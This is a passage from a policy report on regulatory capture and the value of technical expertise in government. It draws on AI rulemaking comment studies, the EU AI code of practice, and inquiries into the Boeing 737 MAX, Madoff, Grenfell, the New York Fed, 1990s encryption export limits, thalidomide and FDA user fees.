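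Organised groups have at least two chances to shape a rule outside the formal comment period. The first comes before the rule is proposed. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research showing that well-organised commenters have extensive influence both before and during the comment period. It adds that they send enormous comments, apparently to "pack the record" for later lawsuits. The second comes near the end, when the White House budget office reviews important rules. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds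 Sway* reports that rules discussed in meetings with lobbyists at this stage were 29 per cent more likely to change. However, the Center campaigns for stronger regulation, and lobbyists may ask for meetings about the rules most likely to change.

If the White House can rewrite a rule after the agency's specialists have finished it, hiring more specialists will do little to protect the rule. The agency would need independence, or at least everyone involved would have to publish what changed during the review.

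These studies compare commenters with each other, not expert agencies with inexpert ones, so we can't infer from them how much influence industry would have had over a less expert EPA or SEC. They do show that having technical staff is not enough to remove business's advantage.

The public record of rulemaking is also shrinking. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how the administration curtailed public participation in rulemaking over the previous year, often on environmental questions, to deregulate quickly. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, an older cause is that rulemaking procedures have become so slow and risky that agencies increasingly rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. Much AI oversight so far has consisted of guidance, voluntary agreements and testing arrangements,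 which may have no public comments to study.

### Who supplies evidence about AI

Tran and colleagues studied the public comments submitted when American agencies consult on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets (consultation files) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a response such as guidance or a report. The dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as supplementary attachments and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments.

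A language model then extracted the citations, each with the sentence it supported. To check the results, the researchers marked up 101 comments by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect, on a measure that combines the share of real citations it found with the share of its extracted citations that were real. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for repeated comments from the same organisation.

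| Commenter | Citations in a comment of equal length (business = 1) |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

Businesses cited 83 per cent fewer research articles than web pages. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

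Wagner describes information capture as working through an excess of technical material. If AI companies were using public comments this way, their comments should be full of studies and data. Tran and colleagues found little of either, and conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means to information capture. They also see a conflict between companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy and how little evidence the companies supply.

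The result is useful but narrower than it sounds, partly because it adjusts for comment length. Wagner is concerned with the total burden on the agency and rival groups, and long comments add to that burden. The researchers estimate that citations rise slightly faster than length, so a company's comment twice as long as a university's would contain about as many citations. They also excluded appended reports, which are the kind of material Wagner had in mind, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

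Companies can also supply technical information without citing anything. A developer that describes its own unpublished safety tests may tell an agency more than a university with 40 references, but the agency will be less able to check it. Industry also speaks through trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government documents at more than twice the rate. Firms may therefore leave the formal argument to their associations.

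In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues therefore attribute the risk of information capture to a small set of organisations rather than to industry as a whole. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. Unreviewed papers are normal in AI, and many are good, but an agency needs people who can judge them.

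Comments show only what organisations were willing to say publicly in writing. They don't cover private meetings, where a company can make claims that no rival or academic will see. The researchers also could not test whether the evidence had any effect, because many of the consultations had not led to a regulation.

### What insiders describe

Interviews are one way to learn about the less visible channels. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts on US AI policy which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mostly about absent or weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. These concerns are closer to Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture than to Stigler's account, in which companies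 seek rules to keep out rivals.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' management of information in nine. Officials' deference to high-status people, one of Kwak's channels of cultural capture, came up in seven, as did influence through the media.

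These numbers measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. A channel that is easy to notice, such as lobbying, may come up more often than one that matters more. With 17 experts, the difference between nine and seven means very little. The study is most useful as an early list of channels to investigate, and it shows that public comments cover only a small part of them. Its recommendations include more technical expertise in government and civil society, which would give officials someone other than the companies to ask.

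Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technology to influence the law, which is a more specific form of information management. A company might claim that data rules no longer apply to it because it uses a privacy technique. It might also develop safety evaluations and alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as intended), then encourage regulators to rely on voluntary standards built around them, which would give it control over both the tests and the criteria for passing.

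This argument describes how safety work can function and does not measure how often regulators have given way. The same evaluation might be both a real advance in safety and a convenient substitute for law. Officials have to find out whether it measures the danger it is supposed to measure, which is a technical question. Expertise seems clearly useful here, provided the experts did not learn to evaluate models at the company whose test they are judging.

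### The European code of practice

Many of these problems arose together in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and the code explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code have a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. Between September 2024 and July 2025, 13 independent experts led the drafting in four working groups organised by the EU AI Office. About 1,000 people and organisations took part.

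Participants did not all have the same access. All of them could send written comments on the drafts and attend large online meetings, but model developers were also invited to separate workshops with the experts in charge of the drafting. One practical reason was that developers would have to carry out the measures and knew most about what was feasible.

Early drafts of the code required every developer of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved this to a list of optional risks. Four risks remained compulsory: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final code kept these four but also told companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they looked for further dangers.

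Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in 2025 that large technology companies had used their privileged access to weaken the code. The Commission has emphasised that independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,000 participants. When it published the final version, it presented stakeholders' role in designing the code as a strength, because the code would suit their needs.

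Both accounts fit the known facts. The developers had better access, and shortening the list reduced their work. But the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that discrimination doesn't qualify because much simpler software can also cause it. The four remaining dangers are also the ones that many AI safety researchers consider most serious, so if the list reflects any group's priorities, they may be those of the researchers as much as those of the developers.

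The companies' reactions also leave unclear who shaped the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. If the industry had written the code for itself, fewer companies would probably have objected, though a company may also complain about a rule it has already softened.

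To choose between the explanations, an outsider would need to know what developers said in their workshops, what the drafters intended beforehand, and whether anyone else asked for the same change. Workshop minutes and a published reason for each major change would have provided much of this information with little effort.

### Agreement, influence and capture

Suppose a developer asks an agency to drop a proposed safety test, and the final rule omits it. Comparing the request with the rule shows only that the developer and the agency ended up agreeing, since the agency's engineers might already have decided that the test was useless. To show influence, a researcher has to show that the agency would otherwise have kept the test.

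Even then, the influence may have been good for the public. For example, the developer may have been the first to notice that the test passed dangerous models. A textual match alone therefore can't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. A finding that business comments succeed more often than others can't meet it either, because businesses may know more about the rule or ask for smaller changes.

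Influence can also leave no trace in the documents. If a company persuades officials not to propose a test, the test will never appear in a draft, so no later version will show its removal. Agenda-setting, the channel of influence that Wei and his co-authors heard about most, leaves this kind of gap. Interviews sometimes fill it, but the people who know most have reasons to slant their answers. A lobbyist may exaggerate his success to impress clients, and an official may prefer to remember that she made up her own mind. Neither can be certain what would have happened without the lobbying.

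Technical capacity could make these cases easier to judge. If an agency's engineers ran the disputed test and published the result, other experts could check whether the developer's argument was right, even without knowing who first made it.

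## What official inquiries found after regulators failed

Official inquiries can uncover much of what lobbyists and officials leave out of public documents, because investigators can often read internal emails and question witnesses. The SEC's Inspector General searched about 3.7 million emails after the financier Bernard Madoff confessed to fraud in 2008. Congressional investigators obtained roughly 600,000 pages of records after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. From such evidence, investigators can often tell whether officials missed a danger or knew about it and did nothing.

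The six cases below vary in how much expertise the government had and in how things turned out. Formal inquiries cover the first four. The evidence on encryption comes mainly from security researchers, and the evidence on thalidomide from histories of the drug.

| Case | Expertise in the responsible body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Skilled engineers, but few of them | Deference |
| Madoff | Little in the teams that examined him | Inaction |
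| Grenfell Tower | Reduced, with much of it in a privatised body | Inaction |
| New York Fed before 2008 | High | Deference |
| US limits on encryption exports | Very high | Harmful rule |
| Thalidomide in the United States | A well-qualified reviewer on a small staff | The regulator kept a dangerous drug off the market |

### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX as safe in March 2017.

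The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how that happened. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to represent the agency. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. They were responsible for about 1,500 Boeing representatives.

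In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about this evidence, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to share it. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

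The FAA also failed to use what its staff knew. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. FAA test pilots in another office knew, because it affected their flight tests, but they did not tell their colleagues, and Boeing did not tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. Nobody at the FAA was in charge of certifying the aircraft as a whole, so a few more engineers in any one office might not have connected the redesign with the request to change the manual.

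In other cases FAA specialists raised objections and their managers overruled them. The committee cites the lightning protection on a different Boeing aircraft, the 787. FAA experts thought the design was inadequate, but managers sided with Boeing. Managers may sometimes be right to overrule a cautious specialist, but in a draft internal survey from 2020, 49 per cent of the FAA safety staff who replied believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as one reason that employees did not report them. Such an agency could hire many more experts and still ignore their findings.

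The FAA mainly deferred to Boeing in certifying MCAS. It accepted Boeing's conclusions without being able to check them, because the responsible officials had not seen the system's final design. The committee went further and called this "regulatory capture". The evidence partly meets Carpenter and Moss's stricter test for capture. Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees therefore planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, which is good evidence that they meant to avoid scrutiny.

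It is harder to show that Boeing caused the FAA to delegate so much. In 2012, Congress told the agency to work with industry on problems in certification. The FAA set up an advisory committee, co-chaired by FAA manager Ali Bahrami and a Boeing employee, and then expanded delegation on its advice. Bahrami later worked for an aerospace trade association before returning to run aviation safety at the FAA. His moves between the agency and industry are consistent with revolving-door influence, but the committee may also have given Congress what it wanted.

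### The SEC and Madoff

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with money from new ones while telling clients that he was investing their money in shares and options. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarises the findings of Kotz's investigation as the SEC's Inspector General. Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff, one of which, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never confirmed with an independent third party that his trades existed.

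Several times SEC staff came within a step of doing so:

| Inquiry | Check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Records from the clearing house that holds shares | Staff got them from Madoff, not from the clearing house |
| 2004 examination | Trading data from the brokers' self-regulatory body | Staff drafted a letter but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
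| 2005 examination | Trades at a firm that Madoff said he used | The firm reported no activity, and an assistant director did not follow this up |
| 2006 investigation | Madoff's options on a particular date | The brokers' body reported that he had none, and staff took no further steps |
| 2006 investigation | Records from his supposed trading partners in Europe | Staff drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

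Lack of skill explains part of the failure. Kotz described the teams in 2004 and 2005 as relatively inexperienced. They concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of his clients' orders. Cooley's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled* quotes their supervisor's explanation that this "was the area of expertise for my crew". In May 2006 Madoff told investigators that his returns came from a perfect "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*, and they did not press him.

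The SEC already employed people with the right skills. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that staff who normally examined investment advisers would have known to verify the returns and find out who held the assets, but nobody asked them. Both examinations of Madoff's firm lacked a branch chief for part or all of the time, so junior examiners often worked unsupervised. The two teams learned about each other from Madoff, and one feared legal liability if it contacted the funds that had invested with him.

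The SEC failed more through inaction than deference, because it could have checked Madoff's claims by sending a letter. Such omissions look worse in hindsight, since the inquiry's investigators knew they were looking for a fraud. But Kotz found that several private firms saw the same warning signs at the time and decided not to invest, although they had no power to demand information. It is fair to expect an informed regulator to have done at least as well.

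Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees, so Kwak's theory that officials defer to people of high status might apply here. Kotz considered possible favouritism, including a romance between Madoff's niece and an SEC official who later married her. He found no evidence that any financial or other improper connection had influenced the examinations. Of the six cases, this is the one where better-trained staff would most plausibly have changed the outcome.

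The Madoff case also undermines the earlier worked example's assumption that a weak agency's approval reassures people less than an expert agency's. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and some were reassured. They knew about the examination but could not tell how bad it was.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread over the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response*. The inquiry's Phase 2 report, published in September 2024, has separate chapters on the warnings the government had received about cladding and on its relationship with its research body.

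The government had strong evidence that some cladding was dangerous 16 years before the Grenfell Tower fire. In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE) tested several kinds of cladding for the department responsible for building regulations. Aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type later fitted to Grenfell, burned violently. The department did not publish the result. Its guidance continued to let builders rely on a test of how fire spread across a panel's surface, which revealed little about the plastic inside. A fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people in 2009, and in 2013 the coroner asked the department to review the guidance. The department had not finished the review when Grenfell burned.

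BRE was the government's centre for building science until ministers privatised it in 1997. It then depended on commercial work, including tests for the companies whose products it assessed. Inside Housing's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* reported the Inquiry's conclusion that BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests". The British Board of Agrément, a separate certification body, had an "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers" and was deceived by dishonest manufacturers, and its certificates gave builders false assurance.

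Privatisation is only part of the explanation, though. The Inquiry criticised BRE's work on the fire safety of external walls from 1991 onwards, when the government still owned it. Despite the faults in its other work, BRE did identify the danger in a 2001 test, so the department had the most important fact and failed to act on it.

One relatively junior official had day-to-day responsibility for the fire safety guidance. The Inquiry found that he knew about serious risks but did not report them to senior officials, and that the department did not supervise him adequately. More expert colleagues might have noticed the danger or told someone senior. But ministers were also pressing departments to cut regulation. According to Inside Housing, the Inquiry found that the government was "well aware" of the risk by 2016, but "ignored, delayed or disregarded" safety matters because of its enthusiasm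 for deregulation. Lord Pickles, a former housing secretary, testified that the drive to cut red tape had exempted the fire safety rules, but the Inquiry rejected this.

The failure was therefore inaction, with two causes that are hard to separate. The department had lost technical capacity, and its political leaders did not want new rules. The Inquiry's proposed remedy mainly addressed the loss of capacity. It recommended a new regulator for the whole industry and a chief construction adviser with enough money and staff to advise the government (The Construction Index, *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings*). An adviser would make it harder for ministers to say that nobody had told them about a problem, but they could still decide not to act.

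### The New York Fed before 2008

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest American banks, had considerable expertise. It employed many economists and financial specialists, and its examiners worked full-time on individual banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervision had failed. Beim interviewed senior staff and delivered his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* in 2009. The New York Fed had not intended to make it public.

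Beim found that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and were slow to look for problems or press the banks to fix them. Many had believed that markets would correct themselves, so they hesitated to impose their own views on bankers. Within the Fed, staff were afraid to contradict their superiors. Some waited to learn what their boss thought before giving an opinion, and people in meetings sought consensus, which tended to remove the sharpest criticisms.

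The examiners also relied on the banks for information, so they had a reason to stay on good terms with them. One person told Beim that he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is close to what Kwak calls cultural capture, and it happened to people with plenty of technical ability. They lacked managers who would support an unwelcome conclusion and a source of information that did not depend on the banks' goodwill. Without these, even a skilled examiner could not properly check what a bank said, so the examiners deferred to the banks.

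It is less clear what the New York Fed could have known than it is in the Madoff case. No single letter would have revealed the coming crisis, and many well-informed people outside the Fed missed it too. Beim also relied largely on what staff remembered after the crisis, when they could easily believe they had seen trouble coming and kept quiet. Their accounts are better evidence of how the Fed treated disagreement than of whether bolder examiners would have prevented any bank from failing.

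Beim advised the New York Fed to recruit expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with banking experience, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and the Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She sued, saying her superiors had pressed her to change the finding. The Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out the case. Whoever was right, hiring an outspoken examiner did not settle how her managers should handle a disagreement with a bank.

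### American limits on encryption exports

In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption. Software companies could usually export a product only if it used short keys, such as a 40-bit secret key or a 512-bit key for the RSA method. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number an attacker might have to try, so a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many.

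The government knew these key lengths were weak when it chose them, since it employed some of the world's best codebreakers at the National Security Agency. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that the permitted ciphers were supposed to be strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break. Outside experts also warned that the limits were too low. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computers to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days, and in 1996 a group of leading cryptographers wrote that such keys offered virtually no protection.

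The United States gave up the export ciphers in about 2000, according to Sophos' *Anatomy of a Logjam* (2015), a security company's account. By then American companies had been importing unrestricted software from abroad, at the expense of their own country's software industry. But many programs kept the code for the weak ciphers, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit it, which they named FREAK and Logjam. Both attacks work on someone who can intercept the connection between a browser and a website:

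1. The browser sends the website a list of the ciphers it can use.
2. The attacker changes the list so that it asks for an export cipher.
3. The website, which still supports the old cipher, replies with a weak key.
4. The browser accepts the key, and the attacker breaks it and can read or alter what passes between them.

A modern browser should refuse the weak key at the last step, but FREAK worked because a programming error made some browsers accept it. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, as slides for the study *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* explain. The website did not sign its choice of cipher, so the browser could not detect that someone had changed it.

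Virus Bulletin reported that more than a third of websites with trusted certificates were open to FREAK. In April 2015, the Logjam researchers found that 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular supported the cipher their attack needed. These figures measure exposure and do not show how many people attackers harmed. Adrian (2016), one of the researchers, concluded in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the old rules had weakened the protocols so much that they were "directly harmful" to people using modern encryption.

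Software makers share the blame, because they had 15 years to delete the old code. The government may also have gained valuable intelligence from the weak ciphers, and nobody outside it can weigh that against the damage. Still, there is a strong case that the rule was harmful, because it left ordinary users less secure long after it had stopped serving any purpose, and its limits were out of date even while it was in force.

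Greater technical capacity would not have prevented this, because the government wanted encryption it could break and its experts knew how to specify it. A less competent government might have set a less harmful limit or failed to enforce one. The case is a warning about any safety rule that works by weakening a product's defences, and about export controls generally, which the US government also used against two AI models in June 2026.

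### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Regulators that work well rarely attract inquiries, but Frances Kelsey became famous for refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The American company Richardson-Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drug in September 1960. Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had just joined the agency as one of its few medical officers. Thalidomide was already on sale in more than 20 countries, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

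Kelsey knew that the company had not shown thalidomide to be safe, though she did not know that it caused birth defects. The company's evidence "looked more like testimonials" than science, the FDA historian John Swann said in The World's *50 years later, remembering horrors brought by thalidomide* (2013). Kelsey also noticed a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she asked what it might do to an unborn child. She held out under constant pressure from the company, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had connected the drug with severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, where some women had received the drug in trials.

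If Americans had taken thalidomide as widely as West Germans did, the United States, with its much larger population, would have had roughly 8,000 cases. That estimate may be too high, because Germans could buy the drug without a prescription, but Kelsey clearly prevented a great deal of harm.

She did so in an agency with serious weaknesses. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects*, Kelsey recalled that many of the medical reviewers were part-time, underpaid and sympathetic to the drug industry. A drug went on sale automatically if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, and she said this had happened at least once. A shortage of time therefore favoured approval, as with American patents. Thalidomide was only her second application, so she had no backlog, and she could stop the 60-day countdown by telling the company that its application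 was incomplete.

Kelsey's expertise mattered, since someone without her training might have accepted the testimonials. But she also had time, the authority to refuse and colleagues who supported her, and the law put the burden of proving the drug safe on the company. The FAA specialists who objected to the 787's lightning protection had expertise too, but their managers could approve the design without their agreement.

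Congress strengthened the law in 1962, partly because of Kelsey's work, and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, according to her obituary in The Independent. The FDA began charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers only decades later.

### The trouble with learning from disasters

Expertise could make regulators less likely to fail even though skilled officials appear in so many of these inquiries. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, and most agencies that oversee dangerous products employ some experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9 of 90 expert agencies fail badly, compared with 3 of 10 inexpert ones. Three-quarters of the inquiries would then be about expert agencies, although such agencies were only a third as likely to fail.

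The same problem affects any other feature that the failures share. The FAA had long delegated work to manufacturers before the 737 MAX crashes made the practice look reckless. In 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification tasks for their own aircraft, according to a government audit cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The committee thinks this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent, but a defender of delegation could argue that it shows the system usually worked.

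The safety record was also a poor guide because it covered only American airlines. In May 2019, the FAA's acting head was still telling foreign regulators that there had been "one fatality in 10 years", although two crashes of the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, had killed 346 people. His figure excluded those deaths because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it counted only accidents that happened in its own country or that companies chose to report.

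Adding Kelsey's success does not remove the selection problem, because people remember her refusal for its outcome. A reviewer who was equally strict about a useful drug would have kept it from patients who needed it, and probably would not have been honored. Kelsey's case shows that a skilled official with authority can stop a dangerous product, but not how often strictness does more good than harm.

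Inquiries may also misidentify causes. An official who has to explain a disaster has reason to blame a staff shortage, and an investigator from the opposing party has reason to blame the agency's leaders. Even a fair investigator knows the outcome and may mistake a vague worry for a clear warning. Records made before the disaster, such as the SEC's unsent letters or the minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting, are more reliable than what witnesses say afterwards.

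The cases give stronger evidence of how expertise fails to influence a decision, because investigators can trace a warning through an organisation and find where it stopped. At the FAA, warnings failed to pass between offices and sometimes got no further than a manager. In the British housing department they got no further than one official, and at the New York Fed staff often kept their concerns to themselves. Comparisons within a case also help. The private firms that distrusted Madoff had the same warning signs as the SEC and fewer powers, so a lack of information or authority cannot fully explain why the SEC failed.

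Hiring experts would have helped most where nobody on the job knew what to check. In other cases, it would have been more useful to require company representatives to report dangerous test results, put a senior official in charge of the whole product, or publish an explanation whenever managers overruled their specialists. An AI testing body would need few resources to publish such explanations, but it would need the independence to do so.

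To learn how often expertise prevents harm, researchers would have to study decisions chosen regardless of how they turned out. An inspector general could draw a random sample of an agency's approvals each year and ask outside specialists to repeat the reviews. This would reveal dangerous approvals that had not yet caused harm, as well as correct decisions that had gone unnoticed.

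## What happened when governments paid for more expertise

Inquiries often recommend hiring experts, but they can't show whether those experts would have helped. Programmes that paid for expertise are a better test, and two have especially useful records. One is an American law that makes drug companies pay for the officials who review their drugs. The other is an experiment in Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the state's pollution auditors.

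### Drug companies and the reviewers they pay for

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, critics of the FDA complained that it was too slow to approve new drugs. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the agency charge companies a fee for each application and yearly fees for their factories and products. In return, the FDA agreed to review nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant advance on existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. A renewal of the law in 1997 cut the standard deadline to 10 months.

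The audit office that works for Congress compared the agency's staffing and speed over the following years in GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002):

| | 1993 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Review staff, in full-time posts | about 1,300 | about 2,300 |
| Share of review spending that came from fees | 7% | nearly 50% |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months | 14 months |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months | 6 months |

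The FDA could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems instead of a final decision, so more applications went through several rounds of review. The share of standard drugs and biological products approved in the first round fell from 54 per cent in 1998 to 37 per cent in 2001. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median approval time rose from 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2000.

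It is less clear that the reviewers became more skilled. A consultant's study cited by GAO found that they were not getting the training the FDA considered necessary, and they left at higher rates than similar staff at other public health agencies. The FDA as a whole did not grow, with 9,013 posts in 1992 and 8,917 in 2000. Its other work lost about as many posts as drug review gained. The law required the FDA to keep up its own spending on drug review or lose the fees, and Congress did not fund staff pay rises, so the agency cut other work, for example by inspecting medical device makers less often. An AI law that pays for model testing could similarly draw engineers away from the office that investigates accidents.

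Most of the gain in speed seems to come from the law. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) estimates that the law caused about two-thirds of the fall in approval times between 1991 and 2002, mostly before 1997. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. They concluded that the amount of money mattered much more than its source. HealthDay reported that staffing had already been rising for about five years before the fees began, which supports that conclusion.

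The 3.3-month reduction can't apply to the whole expansion, though. At that rate, a thousand extra staff would have cut reviews by 33 months, which is longer than the typical review took in 1993. The first few hundred recruits probably made more difference than the last few hundred.

### Did faster reviews let through more dangerous drugs?

*Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compared the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the law, and found no statistically significant difference. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), a related paper by the same four researchers, put the share at about 2 to 3 per cent in both periods.

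In GAO's figures, the size of the increase in withdrawals depends on the years compared. Withdrawals rose from 1.56 per cent of drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34 per cent of those approved in 1997–2000, but only from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent between the eight years before the law and the eight years after it. The FDA reasonably objected that a handful of drugs could greatly change the four-year figures. The same problem weakens Berndt and colleagues' result, because with so few withdrawals even a substantial increase in danger might not be statistically significant.

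Safety problems can also take a long time to appear. PharmaTimes described a later 35-year study in which half of all "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years. Research published in 2005 came too early to include most such warnings for drugs approved under the new law. The later study found these warnings on 26.7 per cent of drugs approved after the law and 21.2 per cent of those approved before it.

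Philipson and colleagues argue that faster access was worth the risk. They estimate its economic value at $18 billion to $31 billion, including $11 billion to $13 billion that went to drug companies. They convert the total into 180,000 to 310,000 extra years of life, and give 56,000 as an extreme upper limit on the years lost to drugs that later left the market.

The conversion from dollars to years of life depends heavily on the value given to each year. The researchers use $100,000, the bottom of the range they cite. At $300,000, the top, the gain shrinks to between 60,000 and about 103,000 years. They estimate the benefits from sales figures, not patients' health, and their losses leave out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Two of the researchers also had a stake in the subject. Philipson had advised the FDA's commissioner during part of the project, and one co-author worked for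 a biotechnology company. However, their upper limit on the harm assumes that the law caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs did no good, and both assumptions raise the estimate.

### Separating the staff from the deadlines

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, published a study with Zucker and Avorn that compared drugs approved under the law with each other to see whether the FDA made worse decisions when a deadline was close. The agency found errors in the data, and Carpenter corrected his figures. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 per cent of the other 226.

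*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a longer study, first examined when approvals happened. For priority drugs under the new law, the chance of approval in month six, just before the deadline, was about eight times the chance in month four. There was no such peak before the law. Approvals for standard drugs bunched in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 after the deadline changed.

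More staff can't easily explain this pattern, because extra reviewers should bring all approvals forward rather than make them pile up in a particular month, as a deadline does. The analysis also adjusted for staff numbers. It is therefore fairly clear that the deadlines changed the timing of decisions, separately from any effect of the money.

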